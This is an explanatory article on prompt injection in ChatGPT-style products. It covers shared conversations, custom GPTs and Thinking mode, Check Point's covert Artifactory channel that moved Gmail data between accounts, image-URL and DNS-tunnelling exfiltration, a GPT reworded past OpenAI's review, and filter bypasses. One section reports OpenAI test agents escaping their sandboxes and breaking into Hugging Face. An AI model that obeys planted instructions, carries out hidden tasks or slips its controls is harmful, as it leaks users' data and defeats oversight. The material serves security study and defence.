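# Shared conversations, custom assistants and extended reasoning as attack routes in consumer AI products

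## How a chat assistant comes to follow a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the model treats text from someone other than the user or the operator as an instruction. The operator is the company that runs the product, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. Early assistants held a conversation with only one person. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, conversations may now include content from many sources, including the internet. Consumer assistants also read their users' email, run code and act in other services.

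Three features of these products make it easier for a stranger to get an assistant to follow their instructions. Users can publish their conversations for strangers to read and continue, build assistants for others to use, and leave the model to work for minutes before it answers. To explain why these features matter, this section starts with what the model receives when a user sends a message.

### What goes into one turn

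Before each reply, the application sends the model all the text it will work from, called the context, including parts the user does not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes the context as a list of messages. The application gives each message a role. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from whoever built the application, "user" those from the person typing, "assistant" the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" the output of programs the model has called.

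A single turn in ChatGPT can contain more than the user's question. It includes OpenAI's instructions and, if the user has opened a custom assistant, the instructions its maker wrote. Memory adds facts carried over from earlier conversations. *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, located the chat-history information in the system prompt, which also holds OpenAI's instructions. The turn can also contain earlier messages, the text of uploaded files, and the results of searches and other tool calls. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the tool calls and their results. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, and the user may not know which part the model still has.

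OpenAI ranks these sources in a "chain of command". Fixed rules in the Model Spec come first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Below these are default behaviours that anyone can change. Tool results, file attachments and quoted text have no authority. The model should treat an instruction on a web page as information about the page, unless someone with authority has told the model to follow that page.

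In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant to include it. But the whole paste sits inside the user's message and carries the user's role, so the model has to work out from the meaning of the text where the user's words stop and the article begins. Under the Model Spec, the model should make its best effort to do this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

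### Why a label does not settle the matter

This problem is usually compared to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a site that pastes a visitor's input straight into an SQL command lets the visitor write their own commands. Programmers can reliably prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving a slot for the visitor's text, which the database engine never executes.

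David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no such slot. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model breaks its context into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next:

p(next token | all tokens so far)

The operator's rules, the stranger's email and the user's question are all to the right of the bar. The role labels also affect the calculation, because training teaches the model to give some messages more weight than others. But this is a learned tendency, whereas the database engine has a rule it cannot break. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that the model won't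 follow the hidden line as an instruction.

He concludes that programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using on the outsider's behalf. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. It likens the attack to social engineering, the tricking of people, and predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist it better than a human employee, though perhaps not at a practical cost. They disagree about how good models can eventually become, but for present systems both give much the same advice, which is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what a deceived model can do.

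Prompt injection is direct when the instruction comes through the chat box and indirect when it sits in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In textbook examples of direct injection, the attacker types the instruction, trying to make a company's chatbot reveal its rules. In a consumer assistant, the person typing is more often the victim, who has pasted in a prompt that somebody else recommended. Writers draw the boundaries differently. *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts uploaded files as direct injection, web search results as indirect, and the instructions inside a custom GPT as a separate "system-level" route. An uploaded PDF seems to belong with the web pages, since its author is often a stranger too.

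### What the three features add

A **shared conversation** is a chat published at a link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with the link to a chat shared from a personal account can open a snapshot of it, which by default does not name its creator. A reader who continues the chat gets a separate, private conversation in their own account. Mistral AI's *Can I continue a conversation that was shared with me?* describes a similar feature, a Continue button that starts a new conversation from the snapshot's content.

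When a reader continues a shared conversation, their first message comes at the end of a context that somebody else wrote. If the reader's copy keeps the original roles, the stranger's messages have the authority of user messages. The reader can scroll up and check them, which is decent protection in a short chat but not in one that runs to fifty screens. Deleting the shared link does not help anyone who has already continued the conversation, because their copy stays in their account. ChatGPT users can also share scheduled tasks, and a recipient who adopts one runs the creator's instructions with the recipient's own app connections.

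A custom assistant is a chatbot that a user configures with instructions, files and outside services and publishes for others. OpenAI calls its version a custom GPT. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that visitors can read the name, description and sample prompts. They cannot see the instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation with the GPT. Chang and colleagues demonstrated how such instructions can steer answers, using a public shoe-advice GPT whose instructions favoured an invented brand. The GPT answered a general question about its purpose normally, but recommended the invented brand over Nike when the researchers asked for a comparison. They report single conversations and no success rates, so the test shows that the attack can work but provides little evidence of how often it does.

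A malicious instruction in a custom GPT can carry more authority than one on a web page. The Model Spec allows for the GPT's maker to act as a developer, whose instructions outrank the user's. The model can therefore work against the user without mistaking data for an instruction, because it can do so while correctly following the chain of command, within the limits of OpenAI's higher rules.

Other design choices reduce the risk. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, custom GPTs do not use saved memory or previous conversations, and their makers cannot read other people's chats with them, so a maker who wants users' data must find another way to get it. On the web, though, a user can type @ to bring a GPT into an existing conversation, which keeps its context. OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create new GPTs and is retiring the product, with a standard retirement date of December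 11, 2026. Plugins, the replacement, also combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

In an **extended-reasoning** mode, the model writes intermediate text, and often calls tools, before giving its visible answer. ChatGPT's version is called Thinking. Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent, searches, reads and reports over many minutes without further input. Both use a loop in which the model writes a tool call, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. The loop repeats until the model writes a message that ends the turn.

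If a question takes thirty rounds, thirty results enter the context, any of which may contain a stranger's text, and the model has thirty chances to send a request somewhere. The user contributes nothing after asking the question and cannot read the full reasoning afterwards. OpenAI may show a summary but withholds the rest, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons.

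eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports a 2026 case in which an attacker could plant an instruction in either a shared conversation or a custom GPT.

### Sandboxes, connected apps and approval dialogs

What a deceived model can do depends on its tools. An assistant runs code in a sandbox, an isolated container meant to have no open route to the internet or to other users. The sandbox keeps faulty or hostile code from affecting anything outside it. As long as the isolation holds, it also stops any private data the model has put there to work on from leaking out.

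A connected app is an outside account, such as Gmail, that the user has allowed the assistant to read or act in. ChatGPT can search the account, use some apps as sources for Deep Research and, where the app supports it, create or change things. It can also use what it finds in an app to write web search queries and, if memory is on, may keep some of that information for later conversations, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

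Approval dialogs decide when the assistant has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account or app offers all of them:

| Setting | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks before reading app information or making changes |
| Allow read actions | Reads without asking, asks before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead with low-risk actions; may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
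| Allow all actions | Carries out supported actions without further approval |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. The approval card describes the app and the proposed action. The approval settings control only when ChatGPT asks for approval, and its access stays the same until the user disconnects the account. If a user has chosen "Allow read actions", ChatGPT can open their mail without asking, whether the instruction came from them or from a stranger.

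### Five facts about any case

OpenAI's engineers analyse these attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the model, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. To compare cases, we need slightly more detail: how the instructions got in (entry), what activated them (trigger), what they could access (reach), how data got out (exit) and what the user could see (visibility).

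In a hypothetical case, a stranger uses a chat assistant to plan a ten-day trip through Portugal, publishes the conversation and posts the link on a travel forum. Ana opens the link and continues the chat. She has connected her mailbox and lets the assistant read it without asking her first.

The attack enters through the earlier turns of the conversation. Halfway down, inside a long list of hotels, the stranger tells the assistant to look up the traveller's bookings by email and to include the details when it requests a map from a website the stranger owns.

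Ana triggers the attack with her next message, a question about trains from Lisbon to Porto. The application sends the model the whole context, including the old instruction. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no unusual action by the victim, and one-click if the victim only has to open a link or file. Ana's case is slightly more demanding than one-click, because she had to open a link and then send an ordinary message. Some setups need less from the user, such as a ChatGPT task that runs automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrives.

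The stranger's instructions can make the assistant read or do only what it already could in Ana's session. That includes reading her mailbox and, if memory is switched on, its saved memories of her, but not any account she hasn't connected. The stranger needs no password because the assistant uses the access Ana gave it.

At exit, the incident becomes exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it. The assistant requests the map from a web address that contains Ana's hotel and travel dates, and the stranger reads them in the website's logs. No email leaves her account, so a dialog that guards outgoing email never appears. The Model Spec warns against this kind of leak and gives the example of a web page that invites the assistant to put a user's social security number into a link. An assistant that checked web addresses for private data before requesting them might stop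 the request here.

Ana gets a correct answer about trains. The search of her mailbox is a hidden task, which is work the model does for an attacker while giving the user a normal answer. She could have found the instruction by reading the hotel list closely, and some products might show her that the assistant had used her mail. Under "Always ask", she would have seen a request to read her mailbox right after she asked about train times, which might well have made her suspicious.

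## The hidden task passed between two ChatGPT accounts

Ana's travel details left through a request to the stranger's website, which a check on web addresses might have stopped. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point Software Technologies, found a way to get data out of ChatGPT without a website. In its demonstration, a planted instruction made one person's ChatGPT read their Gmail and leave what it found in a service that OpenAI ran for its own purposes. A second ChatGPT account, standing in for the attacker's, collected the data there. The first person got a normal answer to their question.

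Check Point published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* on 8 September 2026. Alexey Bukhteyev led the research, according to Divya's *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (2026). A Russian news report, CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026), dates the discovery to June 2026. A few months before that, Check Point had described another leak, from ChatGPT's sandbox to the public internet, in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026).

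The attack needed two weaknesses. Sandboxes belonging to different accounts could exchange data, although OpenAI meant them to be separate, and a stranger could get the model to use that channel against its own user.

### A package store that every sandbox could write to

When someone asks ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet, the model may write a short program and run it in a sandbox. Such programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers usually download from public collections on the internet. Giving the sandboxes an open internet connection would be risky, because code that can download a package can often send data out too. OpenAI therefore ran its own installation of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial program for storing and distributing packages, and let the sandboxes get packages from there.

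The sandboxes had no direct connection to each other, but all of them could reach this one service, as the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it explains.

Artifactory can attach properties to each file it stores. A property is a label with a name and a value, which a company might use to record a build number. Downloading a file doesn't require permission to change its properties, but Divya reports that the credentials in OpenAI's sandboxes could also set and read them. Since the credentials were already in the sandbox, an attacker did not have to steal a password or gain higher privileges.

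Check Point tested the separation between accounts by using one account to write a property onto a file in Artifactory's cache, then requesting that file's properties from another account. The second account could read the value. Correct isolation would have prevented this, so a single success was enough to show a gap. This part of the work tested only whether two accounts could share data, not prompt injection.

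A property could hold plain text or Base64, which encodes any data as ordinary characters, four for every three bytes. A 300-kilobyte attachment would come to about 400,000 characters. If the data was too large for one property, the sending sandbox could split it into chunks for the receiving sandbox to reassemble. The press accounts give no size limit or transfer speed, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have moved a few emails or a large part of a mailbox in one turn.

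TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point calling the result a "shared clipboard". The letterbox comparison used by ilsoftware.it is slightly better, because one sandbox writes a message to a location known to both, and the other reads it and writes a reply to a second location. The sandboxes never contact each other directly, and both use only a service they have permission to use. This makes it a covert channel, a route for data through a mechanism that nobody built to carry messages.

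The channel alone exposed very little, because a sandbox could read only what another sandbox had written into the properties, and ordinary users had no reason to write their emails there. An attacker could not pick an account at random and open its mailbox, as ilsoftware.it points out. To get anything of value, the attacker needed the victim's own ChatGPT to write it into the properties. The accounts of the research do not suggest that the credentials could alter the packages themselves, which would have been a far more serious flaw because other people's sandboxes would have run the altered code.

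### One turn from start to finish

The attacker prepares from an ordinary ChatGPT account. Using its sandbox, they write a command into a property on a chosen file, such as a request for certain emails. They also plant a separate instruction where the victim's ChatGPT will read it, telling the model to look in that property and do what it finds there. The rest can happen in a single turn:

1. The victim sends an ordinary message in a session that contains the planted instruction.
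2. ChatGPT runs code in the victim's sandbox to read the property, and the attacker's command enters the context as a tool result.
3. ChatGPT carries out the command by retrieving email data through the connected Gmail account.
4. It runs code again to write the data into Artifactory, in chunks if necessary.
5. It answers the victim's question without mentioning the other work.
6. The attacker's sandbox reads the properties and reassembles the data.

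The victim's mailbox is outside the sandbox. The model receives the email data through the connected app and has to pass it to the sandbox before the code there can write it anywhere. A conventional sandbox mainly protects what is inside it, but an assistant also has tools, connected accounts and temporary credentials outside it. Even if OpenAI's sandbox had contained hostile code in the ordinary sense, the mail could still have leaked, because the model itself passed it to the sandbox.

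The planted instruction was separate from the command. It only had to send ChatGPT to the letterbox, so it did not need to mention email. The attacker could write the command later and change it even after the link was in circulation. Because the channel worked in both directions, the attacker could in principle also have read one result and left a follow-up command for the victim's next message, but the published accounts describe only one round.

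The accounts of the attack do not explain why a model would obey a command it found in a software package's metadata, since tool results have no authority of their own. The command may have gained its authority from the planted instruction, which told the model to follow whatever it found and was in a message that could count as a user's or a developer's.

The data also left by an unusual route. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on Deep Research, the data went to a server that the attacker controlled. eSecurity Planet notes that the attacker needed no server here, because the data moved from one account to another through OpenAI's own infrastructure. A filter that checks outgoing web addresses would have found nothing suspicious. An employer monitoring its office network would have missed the transfer too, because it happened on OpenAI's side and the employee's computer only exchanged messages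 with ChatGPT.

### What the victim had to do

Check Point named three ways to plant the instruction, and they asked different things of the victim.

| Entry route | Where the instruction was | What the victim did | What the victim could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted prompt | In the victim's own message | Copied a stranger's prompt into a chat and sent it | The full prompt |
| Shared conversation | In the earlier turns | Opened the link, then sent an ordinary message | The earlier turns |
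| Custom GPT | In the GPT's configuration | Opened the GPT and sent an ordinary message | The GPT's public description, but not its instructions |

Pasting a prompt takes the most effort and gives the victim the best chance to notice something wrong. But people do copy long prompts from websites, and they may not read every line of one advertised as a way to improve their CV. This route also helps the attacker because the victim may paste the prompt into a conversation where they have already uploaded files or discussed private matters, which the attacker can then access.

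According to both CNews and eSecurity Planet, the victim had to open the link to the shared conversation and then send a message. The model does not run until the reader writes something, so someone who read the chat and closed the tab was safe from this attack. As in Ana's case, the victim had to take one more step than in a one-click attack.

Sending a message is a small extra step for the victim, however, because the message could be about anything and people continue shared conversations to ask something. The shared chat gave the attacker less conversation to steal than a pasted prompt did, because the attacker had written the earlier turns. The only new information was what the victim added and whatever the connected apps contained.

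A custom GPT gives victims the least protection, because they cannot read its instructions, and those instructions may take priority over their own. The attacker also has to plant the task only once, not in every new conversation. But a custom GPT cannot access saved memory or earlier conversations, so a hidden task there would depend more on connected apps.

Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026), a post from a security vendor, lists more entry routes than the other reports, including emails that the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise and web pages that the assistant visits. Both are well-known routes for indirect prompt injection, and an attacker might have combined them with this channel. But CNews, Divya, eSecurity Planet and ilsoftware.it mention only the pasted prompt, the shared conversation and the custom GPT, so the longer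 list is probably the vendor's guess at how the attack might spread.

Whichever route the attacker used, the attack could work only if ChatGPT could run code in that session, the victim had connected a data source worth reading, the app's settings allowed the access, and the model followed the planted instruction. None of the accounts of the demonstration includes the number of attempts the researchers made or the number that failed. The demonstration shows that the whole chain could work, but not what share of people who continued the poisoned chat would have lost data.

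### Whether Thinking mode mattered

The reports agree that the hidden task and the visible one belonged to the same turn, but they are less clear about how ChatGPT ran the two together. A Japanese report, Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), describes a second task running in parallel with the victim's own, inside the victim's session. "Parallel" could mean that ChatGPT worked through a single tool loop and made the hidden calls at some point before it wrote the answer, or that it handled the hidden task in a separate stream of requests alongside the one that produced the answer.

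Thinking mode would be a natural setting for either, but Mynavi News, Divya, TechRadar, eSecurity Planet and ilsoftware.it do not list it as a requirement. They list a planted instruction, a message from the victim and a session with access to something useful.

To carry out the attack, ChatGPT needed at least three tool calls in one turn: one to read the command, one to read Gmail and one to write the result. Any mode that allows that many calls would have been enough in principle, even without long intermediate reasoning. Thinking may have made success more likely, because a model that plans over many steps is probably better at completing two jobs in one turn.

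Thinking mode would have helped more with concealment. Its users expect to wait, and three extra tool calls would be less noticeable in a reply that takes a minute than in one that normally takes two seconds. Any reasoning summary shown to the user might also omit the hidden work.

Thinking mode was probably useful to an attacker but not strictly necessary, though this is an inference from the mechanism. Settling the question would require running the same turn many times with the mode on and off, and counting how often the hidden task finished and how often the user saw any trace of it. None of the accounts of the attack reports such a comparison, and outside researchers can no longer make one with the original channel.

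### A label that appeared too late

After ChatGPT had read the mailbox, a small label saying "Talked to Gmail" appeared with the reply on the victim's screen. A Finnish report, ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, calls it the only sign that ChatGPT had used Gmail. The vendor Security Arsenal says the interface gave no indication, but Divya and Mynavi News also describe the label, so Security Arsenal is probably wrong.

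Divya and Mynavi News both stress that the label recorded an access that had already happened. The victim could not approve or refuse the access, and by the time they could read the label, the data might already have been in the attacker's account.

The label was also vague. It showed the name of the service, but nothing in these reports suggests that it showed which emails ChatGPT had read, why, or where it had sent the contents. The reports mention no label for the use of Artifactory, the step that turned an unnecessary search into a theft. A user who saw the label could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT had searched their mail for background and found nothing relevant.

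The label's usefulness would have depended on the question. It might have made a careful user suspicious after a question about train times, like Ana's, but a victim who had asked ChatGPT to find a hotel booking in their inbox would have expected to see it. An attacker would therefore do better to publish a shared conversation on a subject that gives people a reason to check their email, such as travel plans or job applications.

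CNews sensibly advises users to watch for signs that ChatGPT has contacted an app when they did not ask it to. A user who notices early can disconnect the account before a second attempt, but cannot recover data that has already been sent. An approval request before the access, which the "Always ask" setting is meant to provide, would have been more useful, although it is unclear from the reports whether Check Point tried the attack with that setting on.

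### The "coerced insider"

Check Point, quoted by TechRadar, says that any AI assistant that works inside an organisation's trust boundary, holds credentials, runs code and reaches connected services can become a "coerced insider". In security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee. Check Point adds that "the model itself does not need to be malicious". An outsider only has to use untrusted text to get it to misuse access that the user granted for good reasons.

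Check Point's version is close to David C's "inherently confusable deputy" but is aimed more at employers. It implies that a company should treat an assistant somewhat like a member of staff, by finding out which tools its employees use, what those tools can reach and what they do. The advice to monitor actions as well as output fits the evidence. Mynavi News lists detecting confidential data in AI responses among the possible defences, but in this case the visible response was an ordinary answer with no stolen data in it, so a company that scanned only replies would have found nothing.

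The comparison is imperfect because "coerced" suggests threats, while the model was given instructions that it failed to recognise as hostile. A human employee could also ask a colleague about a strange request or remember it the next day, while an assistant may do neither.

The attack relied on both persuading the agent and exploiting a conventional security mistake. OpenAI had given sandboxes credentials that let them write to a store shared with other customers' sandboxes. TechRadar therefore overstates the role of persuasion when it says that the flaw revolves around persuading the agent "instead of abusing a vulnerability". If the credentials had been read-only, the planted instruction might still have led ChatGPT to search the mailbox, but the attacker would have needed another way to get the results out.

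Check Point also warns that other platforms may have the same design. This is plausible, since many companies need to supply packages to isolated containers. But the press accounts name no product other than ChatGPT in which Check Point found a writable shared store, and the company has a commercial interest in a broad warning because it sells security products.

### What else was within reach, and how OpenAI closed the channel

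The demonstration used Gmail. Reports of the attack also list Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub (a site where programmers store code), uploaded files and the chat history as possible targets. This follows from how the attack worked, since a hidden task could use whatever the session could use, subject to the permissions and controls on each operation. According to TechRadar, an attacker could at least get what the victim had told ChatGPT in the chat. Someone with no connected apps therefore had less to lose but was still at risk.

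The researchers showed that ChatGPT could be made to read information for the attacker, but they are not reported to have made it send an email, delete a file or change a document. Some of these actions might have been possible if a user had let ChatGPT take them without approval, but they often face stricter checks than reading does.

Check Point told OpenAI about the flaw. The channel had stopped working by the time the researchers finished their report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the Artifactory installation involved. Users did not need to install a fix because the faulty service ran entirely on OpenAI's side. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), a machine-generated summary, still lists the patch status as unconfirmed, although several news reports carry OpenAI's confirmation.

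Retiring the service closed this route for taking data out, but it did not stop attackers from getting instructions into someone's session. Mynavi News points out that an attacker who does so can still try to misuse the session's permissions, but needs another route for the data. To prevent such routes, Divya recommends strictly separating customers and giving credentials only the permissions they need. Either measure would probably have prevented this channel. If each account had its own set of properties, other accounts could not see its notes, and if the sandboxes had read-only access, nobody could leave a note. The reports do not say what OpenAI replaced the service with or whether the replacement uses either measure.

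No use of the flaw against real users is known. Security Arsenal wrote on 8 September that nobody had reported any abuse and that the flaw had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The missing entry means little, since flaws that an operator fixes centrally in a cloud service often never get one. The lack of reported abuse is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because a victim would have seen at most a small label and outsiders could not have seen the traffic inside OpenAI's systems. The best evidence would be in OpenAI's own logs, if it kept them, but the news accounts do not quote the company on whether it searched them.

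It is also unclear how long the exposure lasted. The channel existed in June and was gone by early September, but the published dates do not show when the sandboxes first got permission to write properties or the day OpenAI withdrew the service.

### OpenAI's test agents and their message board

Artifactory was also involved in a separate incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI published its account in August. The models ran in sandboxes meant to limit internet access and communication between agents. According to ilsoftware.it, they discovered on their own that they could write files to the internal package manager, and used it as a message board. They later found ways to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for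 them, and their activity spread to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and to Hugging Face.

The two cases involved different weaknesses. Check Point's channel used the properties attached to files, and its demonstration did not use Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents wrote files and then exploited other flaws to get out. The ChatGPT attack also depended on a stranger planting instructions in the model's context, which did not happen to the test agents. Nothing in ilsoftware.it's comparison indicates that the agents used the installation that served ChatGPT's customers, or that they read anyone's mail.

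In both cases, though, OpenAI had blocked direct connections between sandboxes but given them a shared service where they could leave data for each other. CNews likewise concludes from the Check Point research that changeable data in shared infrastructure can break isolation just as a network connection can. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a model may find such a channel without an attacker pointing it out. In Check Point's attack, researchers found the channel and had to tell the victim's ChatGPT where to look.

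## Custom GPTs that sent out what users told them

A custom GPT was one of the three entry routes for Check Point's cross-account attack, but a dishonest maker did not need a second ChatGPT account to collect users' data. Researchers have demonstrated two other ways to send the data out without asking the user's permission. They used the address of an image in 2023 and the system that turns website names into network addresses in 2026.

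### Data in the address of an image

ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, which uses typed symbols to produce headings, bold type and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes the file's web address, and the user's browser downloads it. In 2023, the ChatGPT page downloaded pictures from any website without a click from the user.

As in Ana's case, the address itself can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request. Here a planted instruction gets the model to write an image address on the attacker's website with the user's last message at the end, and the browser sends that message to the website when it loads the image. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user can't see it in the chat.

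SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* credits two people with discovering this independently in the spring of 2023: Johann Rehberger, who runs the blog Embrace The Red, and Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer at Netograph. In Samoilenko's version, a script on a website added an instruction to text that a visitor copied, and a visitor who pasted the text into ChatGPT without rereading it pasted the instruction too. The instruction could ask for an image in every later answer, so that the attacker's server received each new question.

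Samoilenko warns in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that the same wording could work once and fail the next time, because the model's output is partly random. He found it easy to extract the user's earlier questions or code, but very difficult to extract passwords or the keys that programs use to log in to other services. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might also notice the strange address as it appeared on the screen.

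Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early April 2023. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said this was a feature and it did not plan to address it. The companies behind Bing Chat, Bard and Claude fixed similar problems in their own assistants. The problem remained in ChatGPT while OpenAI added features that made it more useful to an attacker. One was custom instructions, a setting for text that ChatGPT applies to every exchange. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that an image request placed there would send out a summary of each exchange.

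### The tic-tac-toe GPT

OpenAI announced custom GPTs in November 2023, which spared an attacker the trouble of getting an instruction into each victim's chat.

Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes "The Thief", a GPT that Rehberger built to test this. It offered to play tic-tac-toe but first asked for the player's email address, supposedly to personalise the experience, and a password, supposedly for security. It then put what the player typed into the address of a hidden image, so that loading the image sent the text to Rehberger's server.

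Samoilenko had struggled to get ChatGPT to pick a password out of an earlier conversation. Rehberger avoided that problem by having the GPT ask the user for one. This made the theft easier to notice, since a careful user would wonder why a game of tic-tac-toe needed a password. But a GPT that gave tax advice could have used the same hidden image to send out salaries and debts, which users would have had good reason to mention.

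OpenAI checked GPTs before publication and rejected Rehberger's first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". He changed the wording, and the GPT passed. He suspected that a language model did the checking, in which case a small change might sometimes get a malicious GPT through by luck. He then limited the GPT to people with the link, to keep it out of OpenAI's public store. An early academic study, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), also concluded that attackers could easily build malicious GPTs, but it found simple techniques very effective at detecting them. If so, OpenAI's check in November 2023 did not yet use those techniques well.

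Rehberger reported the GPT to OpenAI on 13 November. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages, so he published his findings on 12 December.

### OpenAI's first filter

Soon afterwards, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT web page began sending each image address to an OpenAI server for checking before loading the picture. If the server flagged the address as unsafe, the browser never contacted the website hosting the picture. When Rehberger tried an image address ending in an email address, the server rejected it.

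The programmer Simon Willison (2023) welcomed the change but found the design odd. He pointed out that OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside websites, but it chose to judge them one at a time. Websites can also publish a fixed list of the places a browser may load content from. Outsiders can inspect such a list, but OpenAI did not explain how its server judged each image.

The filter also had gaps. Each ChatGPT app had to request the check separately, and the iPhone app did not yet do so. On the web, Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine loaded. He sent the word "hi" to his server as two separate pictures.

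Nine working addresses might be enough to send any text, since pairs of them give 81 combinations and the letters and digits need only 36. But the transfer would be slow, and the user or anyone reading OpenAI's logs could more easily notice a long run of odd images. Rehberger suggested limiting the number of images in each answer, which would make such a code nearly useless.

In 2025 the security company Tenable found a simpler way past the filter, which always accepted addresses on bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing links to the pages in its index through bing.com addresses that redirect to those pages. Tenable used these links for its own indexed pages, and ChatGPT loaded the images. OpenAI's January 2026 post describes newer safeguards for web addresses. The 2023 accounts of the image route describe only tests, including Rehberger's live demonstration on a volunteer.

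### Actions and the approval dialog

A GPT's maker can also send data to an outside service openly, through a feature OpenAI calls Actions. The maker supplies a specification that gives the service's address, its functions and the data it needs. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) explains that ChatGPT puts this specification into the context together with the GPT's instructions. If someone asks a travel GPT whether it will rain in Porto, the model can fill in the city's name and call a weather service.

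Before that data leaves, ChatGPT can show a dialog with the destination and the data to be sent, and the user can allow or refuse the transfer. Check Point Research treats this dialog as the standard for legitimate transfers. If Rehberger's GPT had used an Action to send the password, the player could have seen where it was going.

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) is more critical. It accepts that GPTs get consent before they contact a third party, but argues that users usually do not know the purpose of the call or which data they will share. The claim about data seems too strong where the dialog lists the data. The point about purpose is fair, because a list does not explain why a recipe service asks for a date of birth or how long the service will keep it.

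Actions grew out of ChatGPT's first plugins, which are a different product from the plugins now replacing GPTs. SC Media describes flaws that Salt Labs, a security research group, found in those first plugins in 2023. One flaw let an attacker install a plugin without confirmation in someone else's ChatGPT account when that person clicked a link. The plugin could then potentially collect information from the person's conversations. Another flaw, in a toolkit many plugin developers used, could give an attacker who knew a person's email address access to that person's private code on GitHub. The companies involved have fixed these flaws.

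A flaw in Actions made public in November 2025 mainly threatened OpenAI itself. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found it while building a GPT. OpenAI did not properly check the address a maker entered for the outside service, so Krut could enter an internal address and OpenAI's systems would send a request to a place he could not reach himself. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

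Krut used it to reach a service inside Microsoft's Azure cloud that gives programs their credentials. With an access token from that service, he could have entered part of the cloud infrastructure behind ChatGPT. He said OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly patched it. SecurityWeek doesn't mention any theft of users' data or anyone else using the flaw.

### Name lookups from a sandbox with no internet access

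On 30 March 2026, Check Point Research published an attack that used the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code and needed neither an image nor an Action. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the sandbox, and the researchers confirmed that direct attempts to reach outside servers failed. But the sandbox could still look up domain names.

Computers use numerical addresses to find each other, so a program has to translate a website's name into an address before it can connect. It sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver does not have the address, it sends the name on to other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and record every request it receives.

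To send data out, code in the sandbox converts it into characters allowed in domain names and splits it into pieces. The code puts each piece in front of the attacker's domain, where a website might have "www" or "shop", and looks up the resulting name. The sandbox contacts only its usual resolver, but the lookup still reaches the attacker's server, which reassembles the data. The attacker can also hide short commands in the replies for a program in the sandbox to read. Security specialists call this DNS tunnelling, after the Domain Name System that handles the lookups.

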